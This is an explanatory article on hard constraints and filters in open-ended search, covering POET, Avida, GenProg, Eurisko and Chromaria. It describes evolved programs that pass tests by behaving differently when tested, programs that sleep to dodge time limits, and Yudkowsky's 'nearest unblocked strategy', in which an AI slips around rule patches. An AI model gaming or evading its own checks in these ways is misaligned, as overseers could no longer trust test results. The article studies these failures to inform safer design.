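# Hard constraints and filters on the tasks and environments that open-ended search generates

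## What a hard constraint on a generator is, and how it can fail

Open-ended search is a family of computing methods in which a program keeps producing new and different things instead of converging on one best answer. It may produce digital organisms, game levels, robot controllers, pieces of code, or practice tasks for another program. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, and is modeled on biological evolution, which has kept producing new forms for more than a billion years without a target. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea later, partly because suitable data and hand-made problems run short as systems improve.

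In open-ended search, the generator is the part of the program that makes tasks and environments, and each one it makes is a candidate. A generator can produce many candidates that are useless or harmful, such as a maze with no way through, a program that never stops, or a question paired with a wrong answer. Builders therefore impose hard constraints, which are yes-or-no conditions that a candidate must meet to stay in the search, whatever its other merits. A candidate is feasible if it meets all of them and infeasible otherwise.

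Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, for example, built a system that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained neural network, then repeats three steps. It randomly alters existing courses, making a gap wider or a stump higher. It trains each walker on its own course. It also tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's current walker when another does better there.

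The exchange matters because nobody knows in advance which skill will help where. The researchers trained fresh walkers directly on each of three hard courses that POET had generated. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and a course counts as solved at 230. POET's walkers passed 230 on all three. They got there by way of other courses, which served as stepping stones, meaning candidates that are valuable because the search can reach later candidates from them.

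*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) formally defines open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict a system's output. The observer's error in predicting the item that appears at time T, given everything up to time t, is ℓ(t, T). The output is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a higher expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer history always reduces the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. An open-ended system has both properties. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the output is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

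Hughes and colleagues compare their definition with four conditions that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution. One is a hard constraint requiring individuals to meet a minimal criterion before they may reproduce. Another is that the representation should not limit how complex an individual can become. On this account, open-ended search needs a constraint on which individuals reproduce, but restricting what the generator can write hinders it.

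### Where a builder can set the bound

A hard constraint can be built into the representation, the code in which the generator expresses its candidates. POET describes a course by a short list of numbers for stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, and each number has a maximum, such as 10 for gap width, 5 for stump height and 9 for the number of steps. The generator can't produce a wider gap because it has no way to express one. Some designers generate candidates with a constraint solver, software that looks for arrangements satisfying a set of logical conditions, so every output meets those conditions. No candidate can violate a bound of this sort, so none needs to be tested for it afterwards, but the bound also limits how far the search can ever go. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Even there, novelty began to level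 off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the task space and the limited size of the agent's network.

A filter tests each finished candidate and rejects those that fail. A filter that controls what enters a pool of training material is a gate. POET makes up to 512 altered courses at a time and scores a walker on each. It keeps only the courses that yield between 50 and 300 points, since a lower score suggests that the course is too hard for the current walkers and a higher score suggests that it is trivial. This range is a minimal criterion, a hard constraint that requires only basic competence or solvability and leaves every candidate that meets it eligible.

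Caps on size, time or number are the easiest rules to enforce because they only require counting. POET allows a walker 2,000 time steps per attempt, admits a limited number of new courses per round, and drops the oldest course when its collection is full. When too many new courses pass the filter, POET takes those with the lowest scores, which are the hardest that still pass. The search therefore favors courses near the filter's lower limit.

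A penalty is a deduction from a candidate's score. It is not a hard constraint, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. In POET's simulated world, a walker that falls loses 100 points. Many of the walkers that the researchers trained directly on hard courses learned to move forward a little and then stop in front of the first serious obstacle to avoid falling. That penalty applied to the walkers, not the courses, but a generator can fail similarly, since the easiest way to avoid breaking a rule may be to stop doing what the generator was built to do.

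### Three ways a rule can fail

Every hard constraint involves an intended property, which the designer wants to ensure, and a checked property, which the test actually measures.

A test can work perfectly and still admit something that the designer wanted to exclude. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) draws a closely related distinction between an experimenter's ideal objective and the explicit incentives in the algorithm. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The dirt counter would still be accurate. POET's filter could fail in a similar way. A walker could score above 50 on a course that is easy at first and impassable later, provided that it stops before the impassable part instead of falling. The score would be accurate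 even though no walker could finish the course.

A test can also measure the right property but get some answers wrong. A walker may cross a course by luck in the one run that is scored, or an image classifier may misread a picture. Such errors make the filter admit some bad candidates and reject some good ones. Taking more measurements helps with these errors but not with the vacuum cleaner, because its counter would still measure the wrong property.

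The remaining failure is that the rule discards something the search needed, which can happen even when the test is accurate and measures what the designer intended. Wang and colleagues describe a case in minimal criterion coevolution, an earlier method in which mazes survive only if some current maze-solving program can solve them. Suppose a new maze is slightly harder than an existing one, and no current program can solve it, though one could learn to with practice. The method correctly identifies the maze as unsolved and deletes it, so the search loses the obvious next step. POET's band of 50 to 300 was meant to remedy this by keeping courses on which a walker makes some progress without finishing.

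Designers usually tighten a constraint when they find bad candidates slipping through, but a tighter constraint also discards more stepping stones. Loosening it to keep those stepping stones lets in more of the candidates it was meant to exclude.

### The same filter, a worse generator

How much protection a filter gives depends on what reaches it. Suppose that a share p of candidates is bad, meaning that they lack the intended property. Suppose also that the filter admits every good candidate and a share e of the bad ones. This e is the leak rate. Out of all candidates, pe are bad and admitted, while 1 − p are good and admitted. The bad share among those admitted is therefore

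pe / (pe + 1 − p).

Suppose a filter with a leak rate of 5% receives 1,000 candidates. If 100 of them are bad, it lets through 5 bad and 900 good candidates, so 0.6% of the admitted pool is bad. If 900 are bad, the same filter lets through 45 bad and 100 good, and 31% of the pool is bad. The filter's leak rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 1,600 to bring the bad share back to 0.6%.

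| Bad share before the filter | Bad share after it, leak rate 5% | Bad share after it, leak rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 31% | 82% |
| 99% | 83% | 98% |

A filter that also rejects good candidates shrinks the pool and raises the share of bad candidates in it. If it rejects half of the 100 good candidates in the batch with 900 bad ones, it admits 50 good and 45 bad, so 47% of the pool is bad.

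An open-ended generator may drift toward the lower rows of this table for two reasons. Selecting for novelty moves it away from the kinds of candidate on which the designer first tried the filter. If it also has to keep pace with improving solvers (the models or populations that attempt the tasks), it must produce harder tasks, and the step from very hard to impossible may be small. Logging the pass rate gives a builder some warning, since in the example the share admitted falls from 90.5% to 14.5% as the generator worsens. But a rise in the leak rate also raises the pass rate. With 90% bad candidates and a leak rate of 50%, the filter admits 55%, and the generator appears to have recovered.

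The leak rate is unlikely to stay constant during a search, because the search builds new candidates from those that passed the filter. A filter may admit 5% of the bad candidates in a random sample, but these new candidates are not a random sample. They resemble their parents, so once one kind of bad candidate has passed a fixed test, its descendants tend to pass too, and the leak rate for that lineage is close to 100%. The size of this effect depends on the search pressure, meaning how strongly and for how long the search favours candidates that score well or survive under its rules.

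An experiment with image classifiers shows how large the effect can be. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took a neural network that reads handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. They evolved images by randomly changing pixels, and for each digit they kept the image that the network classified most confidently. In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced images for every digit that people could not recognize as digits but that the network accepted with at least 99.99% confidence. Nobody would have predicted this result from the 0.94% error rate, which counts real digits that the network confused with one another. It is not a leak rate, because the network had never had to reject anything that was not a digit.

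The generator mattered as much as the classifier. A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with the same pixel-by-pixel evolution. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. With an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. The same encoding had produced images that both humans and the network could recognize on PicBreeder, a website where people choose which images become parents. The difference was who selected the images. When the network did, evolution had to produce only the features that distinguish a class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball, not the whole object.

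The team labelled the fooling images as a new class, retrained the digit network, and ran evolution again. Even after many rounds of this, evolution still produced new images that fooled the network.

This is a harsher test than most filters face. Evolution could use the network's confidence to improve candidates step by step, whereas a yes-or-no filter shows only whether a candidate passed. With less to guide it, the search presumably takes longer to find a way past such a filter, though the experiment does not show how much longer.

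### Whether rules can hold an open-ended search

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether and how an open-ended search can be constrained so that its products are safe. Clune and Lehman, who had both worked on POET, took doubts about this seriously. In ordinary optimization, the designer specifies the desired result and the algorithm optimizes for it, whereas in open-ended search the designer sets up incentives and an environment and hopes for a good result. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many products. Because the path from the initial rules to the results is so long, a small change at the start may have effects that nobody can foresee.

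The paper's examples from nature include both successes and failures. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations. But an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia damaged the ecology and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. The paper acknowledges that it offers few confident recommendations.

One of its research problems, which Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery, is to find the desirable candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. A filter that has to run a candidate to judge it can't prevent harm caused by the run itself, as when a robot controller wrecks the robot. They suggest measuring how well a search can avoid bad regions, and what resources this takes for a given level of confidence. A simple version would reward a search for finding as many new behaviours as possible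 without ever testing a controller that drives into a wall.

Six years later, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argued in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that safety work must come before open-ended agents are deployed. They proposed several kinds of bound. One keeps exploration within a set distance of safe territory. Another, a complexity budget, limits how intricate new products may become so that people can still evaluate them. They also proposed explicit rules that the system must never break, and suggested adding safety conditions to minimal criterion coevolution. They conceded that rules cannot cover every unsafe behaviour, but argued that rules can still prevent some failures. They also held that a system with part of its space cut off remains open-ended because it can explore the rest freely.

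That last claim is the weak point, because it has not been tested by experiment and assumes that the forbidden part contains no stepping stones to the permitted part. The distance limit also has a problem. If the safe territory stays fixed, the limit is hard to reconcile with a definition under which something less predictable must always lie ahead. If the territory moves with the search, the limit restricts each step but not where the search ends up. Sheth and colleagues come close to this problem when they observe that a judgement of safety at one time does not carry over to later and stranger products. They suggest adjusting the complexity budget as the search proceeds, but whoever adjusts it still has to solve the same problem.

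Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on AI risk contains a more pessimistic prediction. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with a story. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It plans to administer heroin, so they add a penalty for that, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize psychoactive drugs in general, and it considers paying humans to administer the heroin. After several more patches it behaves well, until it becomes capable enough to think of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. In each round, the programmers exclude the system's best available option. When its range of options next widens, the new best option tends to be very similar to the excluded one but just outside the exclusion, because whatever made the old option score well makes similar options score well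 too.

Arbital lists the argument's preconditions. A search that is blocked at one option must be able to find a similar option that satisfies the same criterion. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbouring options. And the system must lack an exact test for what people value in that domain.

In the comments under the entry, a reader named Paul objects that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize something and then forbid the bad solutions one by one, and that the argument therefore counts against maximizing explicit goals and little else. The argument still applies, at least in part, to open-ended search, which has no single goal to maximize, because the first precondition requires only a search with some criterion of success, and "passes the filter and reproduces" is one.

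The pattern has appeared in at least one real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each side to hold some tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko put warships in that role and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The organizers changed the rules to slow the swap, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged, so as not to slow the fleet. A reader quotes Lenat's account beneath *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This is one anecdote from the program's author, but it shows the mechanism at work in a program without superhuman intelligence.

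As a solution, the post proposes that a cleaning robot banned from breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, should infer the general rule and leave all vases alone. According to Arbital's entry, no set of human-labelled examples is likely to cover enough of the possibilities. The retraining experiment with the digit network tested the same idea on a small scale, and its result supported Arbital's doubt, though a small classifier from 2014 is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Arbital recommends letting a system act only within categories that people have approved, rather than anywhere outside a list of exclusions. For a generator, that means bounding the representation, which imposes the ceiling that Soros and Stanley warned against.

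The preconditions also show where a rule might hold. Arbital gives the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where anyone can check every square and be sure that none except the centre behaves like the centre. Chess has far too many positions to check this way, but a program can still identify a won game exactly. A program can also check exactly whether a generated program is within a size limit, or whether a maze has a path from start to finish. No amount of search will find a program that is over the limit and passes a correct count. But an exact check can still test for the wrong property, since a solver can learn nothing from a maze that has a path.

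A rule may also hold because candidates gain nothing by getting around it. If bad candidates have no advantage over good ones, the search won't favor them, and the leak rate may stay near its value for a random sample. This condition is hard to meet in an evolutionary search, because the filter determines which candidates reproduce. Passing is therefore already rewarded, and a candidate that passes more easily because it lacks the intended property will leave more descendants than one that has it.

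## Avida: digital organisms that evolved to pass a replication test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of digital organisms from replicating any faster in Avida, a program for studying evolution. His filter removed organisms that failed it, but it did not guide evolution the way the digit classifier's confidence scores guided it towards images that fooled the classifier. Organisms still got past the filter, and Ofria needed three versions of the rule to stop replication from speeding up.

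An Avida organism is a short computer program that copies itself. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* describes its genome as a sequence of instructions, which the organism copies one at a time before dividing. Occasional copying errors produce mutations. Each offspring lands at a random place in a limited space and replaces any program already there. Programs that copy themselves faster take over more of the space, without anyone scoring the organisms or picking the parents.

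Experimenters can influence which programs those are by rewarding tasks. Organisms receive numbers as input, and one that performs a logical operation on them runs its code faster and so replicates faster. The operation AND takes at least nine instructions in the right order. The most complex operation, "equals", compares two numbers bit by bit, and the shortest program for it that Ofria could write has 19 lines. Discover (2005) reported that organisms evolved it in 23 of 50 runs, and never when the researchers stopped rewarding the simpler operations.

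Some ancestors of the successful organisms carried mutations that slowed their replication. Lehman and colleagues note that in two cases a mutation cut fitness by half. A filter that removed slower mutants would have discarded these ancestors, but Ofria's filter removed faster ones.

### A filter against faster mutants

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do well by replicating quickly, or by having a genome that still works after most mutations. According to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, slow but robust populations tend to outcompete fast but fragile ones when mutations are frequent. Researchers call this effect "survival of the flattest". To study robustness on its own, Ofria had to keep replication speed from improving.

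Ofria set Avida to pause at every mutation and measure, in a separate test environment, how fast the mutant copied itself. The system eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent. It kept all the others, even those that the mutation had harmed, because Ofria wanted to observe robustness to harmful mutations. He intended that no mutant should outpace its parent in the population, but the system checked this only in the test environment.

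Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise again. He found that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. A mutant that made no copies during the test was not faster than its parent there, so the filter kept it. In the population, it received other numbers and replicated at its improved speed.

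Such a response is simple to program in Avida, whose instructions include reading an input and branching on a condition, so a program can skip its copying loop when a particular number arrives. The first mutation of this kind may have brought no advantage, because the program would still have copied itself at the same speed in the population. It would have survived the test, as any harmless mutant did. But any later mutation that made its descendants copy themselves faster in the population would also have passed. This would explain why the rates were flat for a while before they rose, though Lehman and colleagues don't report the order in which the mutations occurred.

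In Discover's slightly different 2005 account, the organisms stopped processing numbers when the test inputs appeared. Ofria described this to the magazine as "Let's play dead." They would have lost the reward for the task and so looked no faster than their parents, but they may still have copied themselves. A rule that also rejected mutants that didn't replicate at all in the test would therefore have caught the organisms in the 2018 account but could have missed those in Discover's.

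### Random inputs, and organisms that were fast half the time

Ofria instead drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment, so no particular number distinguished the test. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. For instance, a program could perform a task only when an input was odd, using the random inputs like a coin toss. If the organism skipped the task during the test, it looked no faster than its parent and stayed in the population, where it performed the task at other times.

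Suppose that a mutant performs the task with probability q in any one test, and that the filter removes it whenever it does. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − q, and its chance of passing k independent tests is

(1 − q)^k.

A mutant that performs the task half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test, a 25% chance of passing two, and about a 0.1% chance of passing ten. Mutants that perform it less often are much harder to catch.

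| How often the mutant performs the task | Passes 1 test | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 10% of the time | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% of the time | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Repeated testing therefore changes which mutants do best. A mutant's average gain in speed is roughly proportional to q, since it gains only when it performs the task. Multiplying this by the chance of passing gives q(1 − q)^k, which is largest when q = 1/(k + 1). With a single test, the best mutant performs the task half the time, the same figure Lehman and colleagues use in their example. With nine tests, it performs the task 10% of the time and has a 39% chance of passing. With 99 tests, it performs the task 1% of the time and has a 37% chance of passing. In this simple model, the best mutant's chance of passing never falls below about 37%, but its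 average speed advantage shrinks as tests are added.

A large population also gets many attempts. If the half-time mutant faces ten tests, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. If the same mutation arises 1,000 times, the chance that at least one of the mutants passes is about 62%. One may be enough, because Ofria's system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed were not tested again.

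Repeating the test would not have caught the earlier organisms, which halted on the fixed inputs and would have shown a replication rate of zero every time. They passed because conditions in the test differed from those in the population. Ofria's first patch removed that difference, but the half-time organisms could still pass a single measurement by chance.

### Measuring organisms where they live

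Ofria's third version tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues call this fix successful but don't explain why it worked. It probably worked because the rule now measured the property it was meant to limit. An organism could benefit from speed only by copying itself faster than its ancestors, which the rule would detect. If it hid its speed all the time, it would never replicate faster and so would gain no advantage.

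Comparing an organism with its whole line of ancestors also guards against gradual gains. If each generation is 1% faster than the last, a noisy comparison with the parent may not reveal the difference, but after 100 generations the organism is 2.7 times as fast as the founder.

This remedy was possible because a fast organism in Avida does no damage before it is removed. If a candidate could do harm in use, as a robot controller could, the designer has to rely on a separate test, which will differ from actual use. It is unclear how long the fix took to find. In 2005 Ofria was still telling Discover that he couldn't get the organisms to stop adapting, and the article mentions neither the half-time organisms nor the lineage tracking.

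### Rejection as a selection pressure

The filter helped organisms that behaved differently under test by removing their competitors. Avida did not reward organisms for deceiving the test, and they could not intend to deceive it. Suppose 1,000 mutants would replicate faster in the population, and 999 of them would also do so in the test. Without the filter, the remaining mutant has no advantage over the other 999 and will probably disappear among them. With it, the 999 are removed, and the mutant that behaves differently under test is the only fast replicator left. Its descendants spread at the expense of slower organisms and inherit the behaviour that let it pass the test.

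Rejecting improved mutants therefore creates a selection pressure, which favours whatever distinguishes those that pass from those that fail. The designer hopes that none will pass. Making the filter more accurate on ordinary mutants does not remove this pressure, and it can increase the advantage of the improved mutants that still pass, because they face fewer fast competitors. The organisms could evolve to pass even though the yes-or-no test gave no credit for coming close, because mutation produced variants at random and a variant that passed could multiply.

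The pressure was especially strong here because faster replication is about the most useful trait an Avida organism can have. A ban on a trait that didn't affect the number of descendants would have been much easier to enforce.

### A processor limit and a disabled gripper

Most of the other failures in the collection concern badly chosen scores, but two involve a prohibition. One comes from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and favours candidate programs that pass more of the user's tests. To prevent runaway computations, researchers on one project limited the processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. The time count was accurate, but the researchers had wanted programs that finish. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the fitness function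 or banning particular behaviours eventually stopped this and GenProg's other exploits.

In the second, a team used MAP-Elites to find controllers that made a robot arm move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. MAP-Elites is a quality diversity algorithm, which searches for a collection of candidates that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. In a follow-up experiment, the team disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around. The search found movements that struck the box with the gripper in a way that forced the fingers open. The fingers then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it.

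Disabling the gripper was a bound on the representation, and no candidate violated it, because no controller could command the gripper to open. The bound ruled out only the usual way of grasping, although the team had expected it to rule out grasping entirely. Such a bound always holds for the commands it covers, but the designer still has to show that the unwanted outcome requires those commands.

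### How much the anecdotes can support

Lehman and colleagues collected their stories through an open call on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They drew on 90 submissions to produce what they call a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes, and the contributors became coauthors. They describe the collection as fact-checked and first-hand, but the Avida story doesn't include the number of runs, the replication rates or the genome of any organism that evaded the test. The account in Discover supports the first stage of the story, but not independently, because the magazine's source was Ofria, a coauthor of the collection.

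The story is still good evidence that a pass-or-fail test can select for organisms that behave differently under test, since one case is enough to show this. It is little evidence of how often this happens, because researchers had no anecdote to submit when a filter worked as planned, and Lehman and colleagues did not count those filters. They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well describe what practitioners see, but 90 submissions from an unknown number of experiments can't establish a rate. They suggest a survey of practitioners as a next step.

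Published accounts of experiments may err in the opposite direction. The collection points out that researchers conventionally report only their final, successful experiments. A paper written that way about Ofria's work would describe lineage tracking as the method and omit the two filters that failed before it.

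## Chromaria: how strict a minimal criterion should be

Ofria had to revise his rule because organisms kept getting past it. A rule can also be too strict. Researchers measured how this affects search in Chromaria, an artificial world where they could vary the strictness of a minimal criterion while changing little else.

Minimal criteria of this kind grew out of novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that ignores how well a candidate performs and rewards it only for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter describes each behaviour by a few numbers, such as the coordinates where a robot ends up. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current population and an archive of past candidates:

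ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).

Candidates in thinly explored regions score highest and leave the most offspring, so the population spreads out.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who devised novelty search, tested it on simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends lead close to the goal. Evolution solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when they rewarded robots for ending near the goal, and in 39 of 40 with novelty search. But when they removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than rewarding closeness, which succeeded in 2 of 100. Robots in the closed maze had to learn to get around walls to reach anywhere new, whereas in the open one they could always get somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction.

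*Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) added a hard constraint to prune such useless behaviour. Only individuals that met a minimal criterion, such as staying inside the maze, could compete on novelty. Lehman and Stanley also saw this as a better model of natural evolution, in which all successful organisms survive and reproduce, but in many different ways. In two maze experiments, the new method found solutions more consistently than either pure novelty search or a search that rewarded progress towards the goal.

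### When no early candidate meets the criterion

If no candidate meets the criterion, they all score zero. Selection then cannot favor any of them, and the search becomes random.

Gomes (2012), in *Evolution of Self-Organising Behaviours with Novelty Search*, had this problem with a simulated swarm of five robots that had to share one charging station. He scored controllers by how many robots survived and how much energy they had, and let only those above a fixed threshold reproduce. With thresholds of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20, the search never got started, and its best controllers scored 0.065 on average. With a threshold of 0.03, it got started but did slightly worse than novelty search with no criterion. All four thresholds were low, since later controllers for the task scored above 0.9.

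One remedy is to start from a seed, a candidate that the experimenter has evolved beforehand to meet the criterion. Another is to start with no requirement and tighten it as the population improves. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, tested a progressive criterion that does this. In generation g, the criterion m is

m(g) = m(g − 1) + max(0, S · [v(g) − m(g − 1)]),

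where v(g) is the population's median fitness and S sets how quickly the criterion follows it. They used S = 0.25. If the criterion stands at 0.20 and the median at 0.40, the criterion rises to 0.25. If the median later falls below the criterion, the criterion stays where it is. Candidates above it receive their novelty score and the others receive zero. In Gomes's version, the archive still records new behaviours from candidates that fail, so the search remembers them but does not breed from them, as some systems for designing game levels do.

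The benefit of the progressive criterion depended on how much novelty search could vary behaviour without improving fitness. Gomes and colleagues ran each method 30 times. When they described behaviour by four numbers, including the robots' speed and their distance from the charging station, pure novelty search kept finding new speeds and distances while nearly all the robots died, and the progressive criterion led to significantly higher fitness. When they used only the number of survivors and their average energy, the two methods reached similar fitness. The criterion did not narrow the range of behaviours found. In Gomes's earlier runs it had widened that range, because it pushed the search out of the region where new behaviour was easiest to produce.

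A weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% fitness also beat pure novelty search on the four-number description, so the gain may have come from considering fitness at all rather than from using a hard threshold.

The progressive criterion could also be too strict. Gomes tried setting it at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of fitness. At the 75th, where the fewest candidates qualified, the search got stuck among low-scoring behaviours and explored high-scoring ones less than it did at the median. Presumably it had to go through worse controllers to reach better ones.

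This method needs a fitness score, which an open-ended search without a goal may not have. Its criterion also depends on how well the rest of the population is doing, so a candidate that would have passed earlier may fail because others have improved. Chromaria needs no fitness score, and its criterion doesn't become stricter as the population improves.

### Planting on matching ground

The creatures in Chromaria have coloured bodies and reproduce by planting themselves on ground of similar colours. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) varied how similar the colours had to be.

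Each creature's body is a picture made of pixels. An evolved neural network controls the creature's turning and speed and determines when it tries to plant. The network takes input from a compass and 100 colour sensors, half of them under the body and half in front. If the attempt to plant succeeds, the creature freezes in place, its body becomes part of the ground, and it joins a queue of up to 100 parents that take turns to reproduce. If the attempt fails, or the creature never makes one, the system removes the creature and it leaves no offspring. Every creature that plants gets a turn to reproduce, so creatures don't compete for a limited number of places.

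To check a match, the system sorts each pixel by whether its red, green and blue values are above or below half of the maximum. This gives 2³ = 8 bins: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. The system calculates the share of the body and the share of the ground under the sensors that fall into each bin, then adds up the differences. The paper describes the threshold's direction one way in its text and the opposite way in a caption, but in the experiments a higher percentage always means a stricter rule.

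The check ignores how the colours are arranged, so a striped creature can match a patch with the same colours in solid blocks. It also treats a dark and a bright shade as identical if they fall into the same bin. Offspring start on top of their parents, where the ground is likely to match them, so they could pass by planting immediately. To prevent this, the system rejects any attempt to plant in the first 25 time steps.

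The threshold for planting stays fixed, but what a creature needs to meet it changes throughout the run as other creatures plant. At first, only the coloured border of the world offers suitable ground, and the centre is empty. Each creature that plants adds its own colours, and later creatures can then plant on them.

### Four levels of strictness

Soros and colleagues did 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each, and each run took five to seven days. All started from the same seed creature, which could plant and which a preliminary search had found. Twenty runs used a threshold of 87.5%, ten used 95% and ten used 75%. In the remaining ten runs, every creature reproduced regardless of what it did, and the 25-step rule did not apply.

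Every 250 reproductions, the researchers sorted the creatures in the parent queue into 216 colour bins, this time by the overall proportions of red, green and blue in their bodies. They counted the bins filled over the whole run, which indicates how much of the colour range the search explored. At each sampling, they also counted the separate groups formed by the filled bins, treating neighbouring bins as connected. Several groups at once suggest that the population has split into distinct kinds.

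| Required match | Runs | Colour bins filled, of 216 | Average number of separate groups | Ability to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 | improved |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 | improved |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 | improved |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.16 | lost in every run |

At 95%, the world barely changed over hundreds of thousands of reproductions and remained mostly magenta, blue and white. At 87.5%, the search explored more than three times as many colours, but the number of groups rose only slightly. At 75%, creatures eventually filled every bin and showed the widest variety of behaviour. Without a criterion, the world was chaotic at first and then stopped changing.

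### Why the strict runs stagnated

Creatures still reproduced under the strict rule. The share that planted successfully roughly doubled over the runs at all three thresholds. Some creatures in the strict runs evolved to turn left at an edge between magenta and blue and to plant when they reached a patch of white. They became better at meeting the criterion but hardly changed in colour.

For example, suppose a creature is half magenta and half blue, like the ground around it, and a mutation turns a tenth of its offspring's body green. The differences add up to 0.2, because the offspring has 0.1 too little magenta and blue and 0.1 too much green. The paper does not give a formula for converting this sum into a percentage, but subtracting it from 1 gives a match of 80%, and halving it first gives 90%. Either way, the offspring fails a 95% threshold but passes a 75% one.

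If a green mutant passes, it leaves some green on the ground. Its offspring can then plant there, and they may be slightly greener. If it fails, the ground stays magenta and blue, and the next green mutant has the same problem unless it happens to find a suitable stretch of the border. The strict rule removed these small stepping stones one by one, while creatures that resembled their parents found more and more ground to plant on.

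The pass rate rose both in the strict runs, where the search was stagnating, and in the runs at 75%, where it was not, so a designer could not have detected the stagnation from the pass rate alone. The designer would also have to measure how much the accepted candidates differ from earlier ones.

Soros and colleagues suggest that a longer run may partly make up for a rule that is too strict. If so, some of the apparent stagnation may be slow progress, and 350,000 reproductions are too few to tell whether the strict runs would eventually have reached the other colours. Whether a run is stuck or just slow may not matter much to a builder with limited computing power.

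### Why removing the rule also led to stagnation

Without a criterion, planting did not affect how many offspring a creature had, so mutations that damaged the ability to plant accumulated. Each birth pushed the oldest parent out of the queue of 100, so 350,000 births amounted to about 3,500 generations. If only one birth in 1,000 had destroyed the ability and no mutation had restored it, about 3% of creatures would still have had it at the end, since 0.999³⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03. The real decline was fast and began at once, so harmful mutations were probably more frequent than that.

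Eventually no creature tried to plant, although the system would have allowed any attempt. Many crashed into walls instead. The world stopped changing because only creatures that tried to plant left their bodies on the ground.

Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. Their result supports this for Chromaria, but the design of the world makes the outcome likely. The criterion required creatures to plant, and planting was the only way they could change their surroundings, so removing the criterion also removed the pressure that kept the world changing. In a world where creatures alter their surroundings just by moving or eating, change might continue without a criterion. Testing a rule that required creatures to plant but accepted any colour would have separated the effect of having to plant from the effect of having to match colours.

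### Choosing a threshold from these results

The team's measures do not show the sweet spot between order and chaos that it describes. The runs without a criterion scored highest on the number of groups and tied for highest on bins filled, although the screenshots and planting rates revealed that they ended in a world where nothing happened. Both measures count the colours of the creatures in the queue, which can vary widely even if none of the creatures can do anything. A designer who relied on these counts would have removed the criterion.

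The group count is also hard to interpret. A population with one colour forms a single group, and so would one that filled every bin. A high count may mean that creatures have split into distinct kinds or that their colours are scattered at random. The researchers acknowledge this and note that there is no agreed way to measure open-endedness. An established alternative tracks how long advantageous genotypes persist, but they could not use it to compare all four settings because no genotype has an advantage when every creature reproduces.

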